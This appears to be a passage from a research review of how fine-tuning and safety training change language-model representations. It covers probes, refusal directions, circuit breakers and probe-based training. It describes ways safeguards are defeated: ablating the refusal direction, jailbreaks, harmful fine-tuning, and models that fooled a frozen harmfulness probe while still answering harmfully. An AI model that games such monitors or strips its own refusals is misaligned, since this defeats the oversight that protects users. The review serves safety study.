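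Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked features by how much more strongly each responded to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. Only five features were in the top 64 for both the base model and the chat model. Removing a combination of the chat model's top 64 from its activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from about 100% to 10%, while removing a combination of the base model's top 64 cut it only to about 70%. Fine-tuning had apparently given existing features a new role in refusal. But the combined direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the full refusal direction, so existing features may not account for everything the training added.

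With feature drift, unlike rotation alone, the direction a frozen probe reads may still exist in the updated model but respond to different prompts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the overlap between a model's active features and those of its base version declined smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716 during training, and the features changed most in the last layers. The dictionary in that study did not capture about half of the variation in the activations, so these results describe only part of the change. In Duan's experiment, by contrast, QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers, which suggests that no single depth is safe for every kind of training.

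### Reading a direction and using it

Even if a realigned probe works, the model may not use the direction it reads. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in three models from different families, using a series of directions

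w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes the scatter within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction gives little weight to dimensions where the scatter is large, which helps a probe tell the classes apart. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was, in all three models. At steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did.

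Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC that the receiving model's own probes achieved. Transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The evidence for a general difference is weaker than that count suggests, because nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria, and the probes did better in only nine of the 12 when measured by d′ instead of AUC.

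The transfer results also limit what we can infer from realignment. These three models came from different developers, so a transferred probe can work well even when neither model inherited its representation from the other, much as a decoder can transfer between two monkeys. In Duan's experiment, inheritance is still the most likely explanation because each updated model started from the old weights.

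### Recognizing a request without being able to fulfil it

In Duan's results, when fine-tuning damages a probe that distinguishes between kinds of prompt, the distinction has usually moved within the model rather than being removed. The results don't show whether a skill such as making a toxin would survive fine-tuning.

The information each probe is trained to detect is largely in the prompt, so a model can detect a harmful request even if it has lost other capabilities. Probes may even rely on fairly superficial cues. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a classifier given only the text of XSTest prompts had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.88–0.93 for the probes. On a second set of prompts, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67–0.84, so in the weakest case the activations added very little to the text.

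The toxin procedure has to come from the model's weights, and none of these studies tested whether an updated model could still produce something like it. An old harmfulness probe could recover equally well after realignment whether the model had lost the procedure or had only learned to refuse.

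## Fine-tuning experiments where the true structure is known

Nobody can list everything a commercial language model has learned, which makes it hard to check whether a particular skill has survived fine-tuning. Some researchers therefore train small models on artificial data, so that they know which rules or facts a model has learned before they try to remove them by fine-tuning.

### A thin layer over an old skill

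In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a given letter appears in a string. Most of the training examples involved counting the letter a. They then fine-tuned the models to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one.

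The models seem to have learned this shortcut. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step), they could no longer report the number of a's. But removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new one, and the number of a's could still be recovered from the activations with linear probes. Jain and colleagues call this small change on top of an intact skill a wrapper. With a learning rate ten times higher, the probes lost accuracy, so the old skill was less well preserved. Retraining gave weaker evidence of an intact skill. Models that had hardly been trained to count b's before fine-tuning needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count b's instead.

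Jain and colleagues also trained models to write simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. One treatment cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. When both models were then trained to write twists, 56% of the treated model's stories had one after 30 steps, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The treated model had evidently kept something that helped it relearn to write twists.

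Facts can survive in the same way. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model the biographies of 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether it still held the facts, they retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the test answers, so the model had to recall them from its earlier training. It got about 96% right, even when the retraining began after the fine-tuning had finished.

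### A grammar with rules to delete

These experiments don't show how long hidden knowledge lasts if fine-tuning continues. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this using an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sequence starts as a single root symbol. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, more rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. The language has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each can expand into any of six pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols at the same level, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole tree of replacements from the tokens.

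Generating a sequence takes 15 expansions, so the grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sequences, or about 11 trillion. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token. To do this well, the model had to infer the hidden symbols from the context, and it learned to represent the six synonyms for a symbol in nearly the same way.

For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol at every level and trained the model on sequences that used only the rest. This left about 344 million possible sequences. The data contained nothing new, and the training included no explicit penalty for using a deleted rule. Someone who moves from Britain to America and no longer hears "lorry" for "truck" may stop saying the word long before they stop understanding it. The same could be true of the model and the deleted rules, so they measured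 use and understanding separately.

To measure how often the model used the deleted rules, the researchers had it write thousands of sequences and counted how many expansions followed one of those rules. Before fine-tuning, half of the expansions did.

To examine the internal representations, they took a sequence x and replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym to make a second sequence, x′. They then compared the activations from which the model predicts the last token:

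q = (1/d) · average of ĥ(x)·ĥ(x′)

Here ĥ is the activation with each of its d numbers rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A value of 1 means the model treats the synonyms as identical. As a baseline, the researchers also replaced the symbol with one that has a different meaning, which shows how low q falls.

The third measurement tests whether the model can still use deleted rules that appear only in the context. In the test sequences, the four expansions that lead to the last token follow kept rules, and the other 11 follow deleted ones. The model can predict the last token well only if it can still use the deleted rules in the preceding context. Luo and colleagues measured the model's loss on the last token, which is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability.

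### Fast changes in output and slow changes inside

The model soon almost stopped using the deleted rules. It dropped those at the lowest level first, where symbols expand directly into tokens, and those at the root last. The time this took grew roughly as

k^(ℓ/2)

where k is the number of expansions kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues suggest that this happens because a change higher in the tree has a weaker effect on the probability of any particular token, so the model gets a weaker training signal. They acknowledge that their derivation is justified only for the lowest level. A simplified version of the model with fixed internal features matched the real one there but was too slow at the levels above.

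The representations lasted much longer than the model's use of the deleted rules. The similarity q stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and the loss on sequences with deleted rules in the context stayed close to the best possible value. Eventually q fell, and the loss rose at about the same time. The representations at all three levels tested began to decay at similar times, although the model had learned the levels one after another in pretraining.

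Before this decay, the model could still interpret the deleted rules without starting to use them again. Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence, written with a mixture of kept and deleted rules, to complete. It nearly always continued with kept rules that fitted the first half. By contrast, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found that a different prompt can bring back abilities that a language model appears to have lost in fine-tuning. Much later in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the model often wrote a second half that didn't fit the first, but only when the first half contained deleted rules, because it could no longer interpret them.

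A fall in the similarity measure q doesn't by itself prove that the information was lost. If fine-tuning rotated the whole code, q would stay at 1 because both activations would rotate together. But if the deleted rules moved to a separate code, q would fall even though the information was still there. The study's linear probes have the same weakness, because the researchers trained them on kept rules and tested them on deleted ones. The rising loss and the mismatched second halves show that the model could no longer use the information, but they don't rule out that it remained in a form the later layers couldn't read.

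### Relearning before and after the decay

Retraining is a better test. Luo and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. They counted how many steps each copy needed before 45% of its expansions at a given level used the deleted rules. For comparison, they trained a network with random weights on the same data.

If retraining began after the output had changed but before the representations decayed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the random network learned them, with the greatest advantage at the root. If retraining began after the decay, the model relearned only the root rules faster than the random network. It relearned the others more slowly, so by the relearning standard fine-tuning had removed those other rules.

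That standard can mislead, as the lowest level shows. The random network learned this level in very few steps, while the fine-tuned model was slower at every stage, even when its representations were intact, because it first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed at all levels as fine-tuning continued, starting before the probes lost accuracy. Slow relearning can therefore indicate strong suppression rather than removal. These results come from a single run, and a model trained only on the restricted grammar would have been a fairer reference.

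### A steady push and accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to different kinds of movement in the weights. They trained the model with Adam, a standard algorithm that rescales each update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate, η. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes vary randomly because each batch contains different examples, they mostly cancel out, and the typical distance is only η√t. The time needed to move a distance D is therefore

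t = D/η with a steady push

t = (D/η)² with random pushes

In their account, a steady push changes the output, while noise slowly degrades the representations. Lowering the learning rate η from 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻⁵, a factor of 3.3, should therefore make suppression take about 3.3 times as long and the loss of representations about 11 times as long. Results at three learning rates fitted this pattern. The output curves lined up when they rescaled time in proportion to η, and the q curves did so when they used η². Late in training, the distance of the weights from their original values also grew roughly as √t, as expected for noise.

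The table gives both times as multiples of their values at 10⁻⁴. The last two rows extrapolate to rates that they didn't test.

| Learning rate | Time until output changes | Time until representations decay |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁴ | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 1 |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 3.3 | 11 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10,000 |

A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which a model has stopped using a rule but still retains it, even relative to the time its output takes to change.

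Ordinary training keeps making unwanted tokens less probable even after the model has almost stopped producing them, and this continued pressure might have damaged the representations. To check, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token less than about 1/3,000 as probable as the model's most probable token. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but q declined just as before. This rules out continued suppression as the main cause of the decay. It doesn't rule out every other steady pressure on the representations, so the case for noise as the cause also depends on the learning-rate results.

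They also tried two ways of controlling how far the weights moved. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks each weight towards zero by a fraction ηλ at every step, where λ sets its strength. The alternative pulls each weight back towards its pretrained value θ₀ by the same fraction:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Neither technique changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules. Strong weight decay made the representations decay sooner, after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps with a learning rate η of 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 0.1. A strong enough pull towards the old weights preserved the representations for the whole run, while the output stayed suppressed. Suppression needs only a small change in the weights, so a model can apparently remain in this state as long as something keeps its weights near their original values.

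### Other explanations for the slow decay

The idea that noise alone can change a network's code is older than this study. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a simple network that multiplies its input by one matrix, U, and then by another, W. Rotating the hidden code changes nothing in the output if W rotates to compensate:

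(WQ)(Q⁻¹U)x = WUx

The network therefore has many equally good solutions. Training corrects changes that harm the output, but not changes that move the network from one good solution to another. Random variation between examples keeps moving the network among these solutions, so its hidden code rotates while it still does the task correctly. This resembles the drift in the mouse's parietal cortex.

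In that network, the rate of drift grows with η³, because noise pushes the weights along the set of good solutions only when another fluctuation has already moved them slightly off it. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻⁵ would then delay drift by a factor of 37 instead of 11. Pashakhanloo (2025) showed in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* that the exponent is 2 when the noise pushes directly along the set and 3 when it doesn't. The square law that Luo and colleagues found may therefore depend on the network and on their use of Adam. Pashakhanloo also found that inputs the network has learned to ignore add noise, and that drift speeds up as these inputs become more varied.

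Drift moved the code in the two-layer network without harming the task, but in Luo and colleagues' network it eventually destroyed the deleted rules. This is probably because the two-layer network was still being trained on its task, which kept both layers matched. Nothing in Luo and colleagues' restricted data kept the later layers matched to the code for the deleted rules. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's results are consistent with this explanation, as representations drifted more slowly for inputs that appeared more often in training.

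Fine-tuning on new facts may damage old ones in a less random way. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer about two groups of fictional people, A and B. The answers to questions about group A (home towns, employers and so on) came from one list, and those about group B came from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's list. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in training, before slowly declining again.

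The collapse happened because early training pushed the model towards group B's list as a whole. Questions about different people look alike, so this push also moved the activations for group A, all in the same direction. As with the shift of +2 in the two-class example, the facts kept their positions relative to one another, but a fixed readout gave the wrong answers. When the researchers subtracted the average change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In normal training, the shift partly reversed once it began to interfere with learning the individual new facts.

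Palit and colleagues attribute the slow decline to interference rather than noise. In a simplified model, the activations for each old fact drifted towards the answers to similar new questions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Luo and colleagues' account, because their fine-tuning data contained no new facts to interfere with the deleted rules. Real fine-tuning usually teaches something new, so it could cause both kinds of damage.

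Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary language model with about a billion weights, on facts it already knew. Fine-tuning it on new facts reduced its recall of the old ones. Removing the largest single component of the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Without this step, recall of the old facts recovered during training when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. They suggest that a real product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

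The learning rate matters in other ordinary models too. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Among versions that fitted these data equally well, those trained with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their representations had rotated further from the originals.

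The rotation grew fastest in the first steps, which doesn't look like noise accumulating slowly. Rofin and colleagues instead explain the rotation by how the loss changes along each step. Doubling a step's length roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the improvement in the loss, so a model that takes large steps rotates further to reach the same result. Both studies give developers who want to preserve a model's abilities a reason to use low learning rates, but the representations of real models can evidently change early in fine-tuning as well as late.

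### From a grammar to natural language

Luo and colleagues repeated their experiment with English and French. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between the two languages, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It had almost stopped writing French long before step 100.

The researchers couldn't swap synonymous rules in real text, so they tested whether the model still distinguished a French sentence from the same words in a scrambled order. It did until about step 100, after which its activations for the two versions became increasingly similar. Around the same time, French context began to help less in predicting English. By the end of fine-tuning, coherent French context helped hardly more than random French sentences.

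This experiment had a better reference for the relearning test, a model trained only on English. When the researchers resumed bilingual training from step 100 of fine-tuning, the model recovered its French almost immediately, but from step 1,000 or later it was nearly as slow as the English-only model. By the relearning standard, fine-tuning had first suppressed French and then largely removed it. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the model on French alone, when they used English and Turkish, and when they turned off weight decay.

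The delay was much shorter than in the grammar, though. A hundred steps is about 3.3 million tokens, or a thousandth of the pretraining data. By a hundredth of the pretraining data, the model had lost most of its advantage in relearning French. The learning-rate tests were done on the grammar, so it isn't clear that noise caused the loss of French.

The results for larger models are limited. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python code rewritten to use only one style of indentation or text formatting. They found similar delays only in some cases. Formatting habits also differ greatly from a skill such as planning a synthesis.

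None of their experiments used reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train refusals. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on a new task. Models forgot more when their outputs on the new task moved further from the original model's, and reinforcement learning tended to move them less. This suggests that hidden abilities might last longer under reinforcement learning, but that has yet to be tested with known rules.

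### What this suggests for safety fine-tuning

None of these experiments tried to remove a dangerous skill, so we can only infer what they imply for safety training. The main prediction is that a short fine-tune with a low learning rate will suppress a skill long before removing it. Zheng and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ as typical learning rates for large language models. French began to decay after about 100 steps at 6×10⁻⁵. If the square law also held there, the decay would begin after about 3,600 steps at 10⁻⁵ and 360,000 at 10⁻⁶. These figures come from one small model and could be far off for a large one, but Zheng and colleagues' experiment fits the prediction. They fine-tuned their model at 5×10⁻⁶ for 62,500 steps, and it kept nearly all of its old facts.

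A much longer fine-tune might gradually remove a skill that the model never uses. But the model would keep using some of the knowledge behind the toxin procedure to answer ordinary chemistry questions. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's result for frequent inputs suggests that this would slow the decay.

Safety training also differs from Luo and colleagues' method, which only narrowed the data. Their model never saw a deleted rule during fine-tuning, either in the context or as an answer, whereas refusal training gives the model practice at recognizing harmful requests. The toxin procedure is still much like a deleted rule, because it doesn't appear in the refusals. The model gets no practice at producing it, but nothing in the training targets the representations that store it.

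Because gradient ascent targets the harmful text directly, it can push steadily on the representations that produce the text, and any damage could happen on the faster timescale, proportional to 1/η. It may also keep pushing after the text has become very improbable, so the bounded-loss result doesn't apply. But a stronger push doesn't guarantee that training removes the capability, since changing the last few layers may be enough to make the text improbable.

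## What refusal training changes inside a model

The experiments on small models suggest that a short round of safety training should leave a harmful skill largely intact. In 2024, three groups of researchers examined what had changed inside safety-trained models, and each found a small addition to mechanisms that were still in place.

### Three early studies

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training minimizes

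−log σ(β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is how far the log probability of a response has risen since training began, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the probabilities of the two responses, so DPO also scores the model on its output alone.

Some of GPT-2's weights form vectors that, when activated, push the output towards toxic words. Lee and colleagues found these vectors still in place after DPO, but the model's activations had shifted away from the regions that trigger them. This is suppression, but of a habit of wording rather than a technical skill.

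Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial task in which safety depends on the combination of verb and object, as in the harmless "design a cycle" and the unsafe "design a bomb". Rules for replacing one token with another stood in for verbs, and strings from an invented grammar stood in for objects. Safety training taught a small transformer to answer unsafe combinations with a fixed "null" token. The researchers compared three training methods: imitating the null answer, DPO, and a form of unlearning that adds gradient ascent on the original answer.

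They then examined how training had changed the weights in the last layers. If a layer multiplies an incoming activation a by a matrix W, and training changes W by ΔW, the new output is

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

ΔWa, the change training made to the layer's output for an incoming activation a, was close to zero for safe inputs. It was much larger for unsafe inputs and lay mostly in a few directions that the original weights W could hardly produce. The old output Wa is still part of the sum for a given activation, so training had mainly added a signal that later layers could use to switch to the null answer. After training, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones. Increasing ΔW beyond its trained size made the weakest of the three methods more robust without harming performance on safe inputs, which suggests that the added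 signal controls refusal.

Some prompts got past the training because they produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so ΔW hardly acted on them. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and weight changes when they compared two Llama base models with their chat versions, but that comparison includes everything Meta did to turn the base models into assistants, not just safety training.

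The artificial task made suppression likely from the start because many of its replacement rules were unsafe with some strings and safe with others, so the model needed to keep them. It would not have this reason to keep a skill that is useful only for causing harm.

The most direct evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several positions just before the reply. They then chose the difference that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else.

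Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the chosen direction from the activations removed most of these refusals, and the models wrote harmful answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Erasing a direction does not teach a model anything new, and Arditi and colleagues used no examples of harmful answers, so whatever the models wrote came from weights that safety training had left usable. However, the judge model checked only whether the answers were harmful, not whether they were correct. One published example, a defamatory article about a president, takes no specialized knowledge to write. The experiment therefore shows that refusal-trained models can still write this kind of text, but it is weaker evidence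 that they can still correctly describe a synthesis with a dozen exact steps.

Refusal in some models depends on more than this direction. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% without its standard system prompt but only 23% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for a single direction by contrasting two sets of prompts, which can blend several signals into one. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, instead compared the same model before and after training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its average score on StrongREJECT, a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer, they then fitted

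h_new ≈ W h_old + b

W is an alignment map like those used for brain recordings, except that it maps the old coordinates to the new ones and the researchers were interested in the map itself. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I represents what training changed. A singular value decomposition of W − I sorts these changes into perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest.

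After supervised training, one direction was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers, but the number needed peaked around layer 20. The largest direction predicted refusal well in later layers, and removing it eliminated the refusals that training had taught. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to fictional or hypothetical framing and weakened the refusal signal, while another responded to mentions of ChatGPT and strengthened it. Removing a third direction made the model stop refusing one family of jailbreaks but did not affect its refusals of the others.

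Pan and colleagues also found directions that predicted refusal but were nearly perpendicular to the one obtained by Arditi's method. They conclude that the single direction is probably a sum of several. The model had learned some fairly superficial cues, too. After training on 80 examples of each of five kinds of jailbreak, prompts reworded to avoid those cues still succeeded 42% of the time, while the other four kinds' success rates had fallen to 12% or less.

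Pan and colleagues started from a chat model that could already recognize plainly harmful requests. Their map shows only what the extra training added or strengthened, and would omit any older safety feature that this training did not change.

It was also unclear whether the single direction, which came from contrasting harmful and harmless instructions, represented the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or both. Zhao and colleagues helped to resolve this by finding that models encode the two separately, so a working harmfulness probe doesn't show that refusal is intact. The harmfulness directions they found also differed between categories of risk.

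### Moving harmful representations on purpose

Refusal training specifies what the model should write, and the activations change only as a means to that end. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained the activations directly. Their method, representation rerouting, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and minimizes

c₁ · max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))) + c₂ · ‖h_old(y) − h_new(y)‖

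Here x is harmful text, y is text on which the model should behave as before, and h_old comes from the frozen copy. The first term turns the activations for harmful text until they are at least 90 degrees from their original direction, and the second keeps other activations in place. The weight c₁ falls during training while c₂ rises.

Zou and colleagues also tried pushing every harmful activation towards one random vector, as the unlearning method representation misdirection does, but this version failed to converge. With the cosine loss, activations for harmful text often became much larger, although the formula doesn't require this. When a treated model starts a harmful answer, its output tends to become meaningless.

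This loss comes close to directly training the model to move the information elsewhere. A layer that still reads the old directions receives no signal from an activation perpendicular to them, which would explain the meaningless text, but the perpendicular activation may still contain the information. Training can bring the first term to zero either by applying the same rotation to all the harmful activations or by scattering them in ways that depend on the details of each text. Anyone who knew the shared rotation could reverse it, as in the two-class example at 90 degrees, but recovery would be much harder if the activations were scattered.

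Later tests suggest that much of the ability survives. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, obtained harmful output for every request tested, using an attack that requires access to the model's internals. Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks. But for the question of removal, whether the model can still produce the output matters more than whether an ordinary user could obtain it.

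*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tested how well circuit breakers resist fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B then succeeded 22–27% of the time, compared with 69–75% after ordinary fine-tuning without circuit breakers. Circuit breakers gave real protection, but ten examples are far too few to teach the range of harmful answers in the test sets, so the model must have kept much of what it needed to write them.

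The effect also depends on the text used for training. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) applied circuit breakers to four reasoning models. Harmful answers fell from 33% to 2% in one model and from 23% to 17% in another, but hardly changed in the other two. They suggest that the training texts were too unlike those models' own writing. If so, rerouting changes how a model represents certain texts but may leave the same knowledge untouched when the model expresses it in another style.

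None of these studies compared the treated model with one that had never seen the harmful material. Their evidence rules out complete loss of the capability, but not partial loss.

### Training against a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, released in September 2026, uses a harmfulness probe as the training signal. The researchers started with two models that complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, whose developers had not built in a moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the refusal direction. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote its own answers and a probe scored every token, with positive scores meaning harmful. The loss was

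average over tokens of max(0, 1 + score) + β · KL

The first term stops affecting training once a token's score is −1 or lower. KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary text have moved from those of the original model. The researchers froze the probe in some runs and updated it after every step in others. They also tried a set of 16 nonlinear probes in place of the single linear one.

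The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests, followed by the AUC of a linear probe trained afresh on the finished model.

| Training signal | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, fresh probe | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
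| Updated set of 16 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

When the probe was frozen, the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The scores of harmful and harmless answers had moved down together until both were on the safe side of the threshold. The two-class example showed the same shift in the opposite direction. Here the training rewarded the model for making the probe stale, whereas routine updates can do so by accident.

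A shift of this kind no longer works if the probe is updated throughout training. The updated linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, and harmful answers became much rarer. As in the distilled models, the angle probably overstates how much the change matters to a probe. But the fresh probes in the table are clear evidence that a linear probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless text.

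At the chosen checkpoints, the treated models explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model took "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, or broke down into garbled text. In one such harmless recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it was partly responding to the topic rather than to any harm in the answer.

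Removing refusal directions had little effect on the models because they weren't relying on refusal. The harmfulness scores of the models trained with updated probes changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the score of the ordinary, refusal-trained Llama 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.76. Judging by this test alone, training against a probe seems to have changed the models much more deeply than refusal training did.

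Further fine-tuning gave the opposite result. The researchers trained several of the Llama models on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content:

| Llama 3 8B model | Harmfulness before | After 400 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Updated set of 16 probes | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The harmless conversations could not have taught the model to write harmful answers, so it must have kept the ability throughout. Training against the probes had suppressed that ability in a way that was easy to undo but didn't depend on the refusal direction.

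The researchers suggest an explanation they have not tested. The probe-trained models were the compliant Llama plus a small LoRA correction, which further training may have overridden. The ordinary model had gone through Meta's full safety training and was not a compliant model with a small correction added. If this is right, the difference comes from how the models were built, not from training on activations as such. One experiment that would help separate the two explanations is to teach the compliant Llama to refuse using a small LoRA correction, then fine-tune it on the same conversations.

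The advantage of ordinary refusal training also had limits. When a fifth of the 400 conversations were harmful, the score of the model trained this way rose to 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the model trained against 16 probes.

### When later fine-tuning weakens safety

Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model for mathematics, medicine or finance, and the model may then answer requests it used to refuse. As with capabilities, the later training may have removed the refusals or only hidden them in the network. Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk about the study by Li and colleagues, takes the second view: "post-training does not erase safety, it masks it."

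Li and colleagues mainly studied models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length. Two of these models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in one test set. Adding safety reminders or examples to the prompt lowered these rates to 17–27% and 23–34%, but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5 to 13 percentage points. Li and colleagues took this trade-off as a sign that reasoning and safety were competing.

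To test the idea, they removed the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input:

importance = |W| · ‖X‖

Researchers scored a model's weights once on reasoning problems and once on safety data. They then removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. Harmful answers became much rarer, while removing a random 20% of the network had no such effect.

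The repair method SafeReAct trains the full model so that its activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model. It is similar to representation rerouting, but with a chosen target for the activations. After 300 steps, harmful answers had fallen to 0–1% in all four reasoning models, and accuracy on mathematics had fallen by no more than 2 points. In a medical model, harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%.

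These results show that safe behaviour is easy to restore, but they are weaker evidence that the original safety training survived. The researchers chose the 40% and 30% cut-offs based on how safe the pruned model was on one of the test sets, which favours the masking hypothesis. The pruning also spared the weights most important for safety data, unlike the random pruning. Three of the four models were distilled from R1, and Li and colleagues say these were not trained from safety-aligned models. If those models had little safety training, some of what SafeReAct brought out may come from pretraining, the distillation data or SafeReAct's own training.

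Asif and Amiri reach a different conclusion, that fine-tuning displaces and distorts the structures behind refusal. They described refusal by a small set of k directions, which form the columns of a matrix B₀. During fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, they estimated the directions again at several points, as B_t, and calculated

drift = 1 − (1/k) · ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖*

The last part, the nuclear norm, sums the cosines of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. Drift is therefore 0 if the two sets span the same space and 1 if they are perpendicular. The researchers also measured how closely activations for harmful prompts still aligned with the old directions. Their method, RefusalGuard, penalizes any change to the activations along the old directions.

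| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with old refusal directions | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
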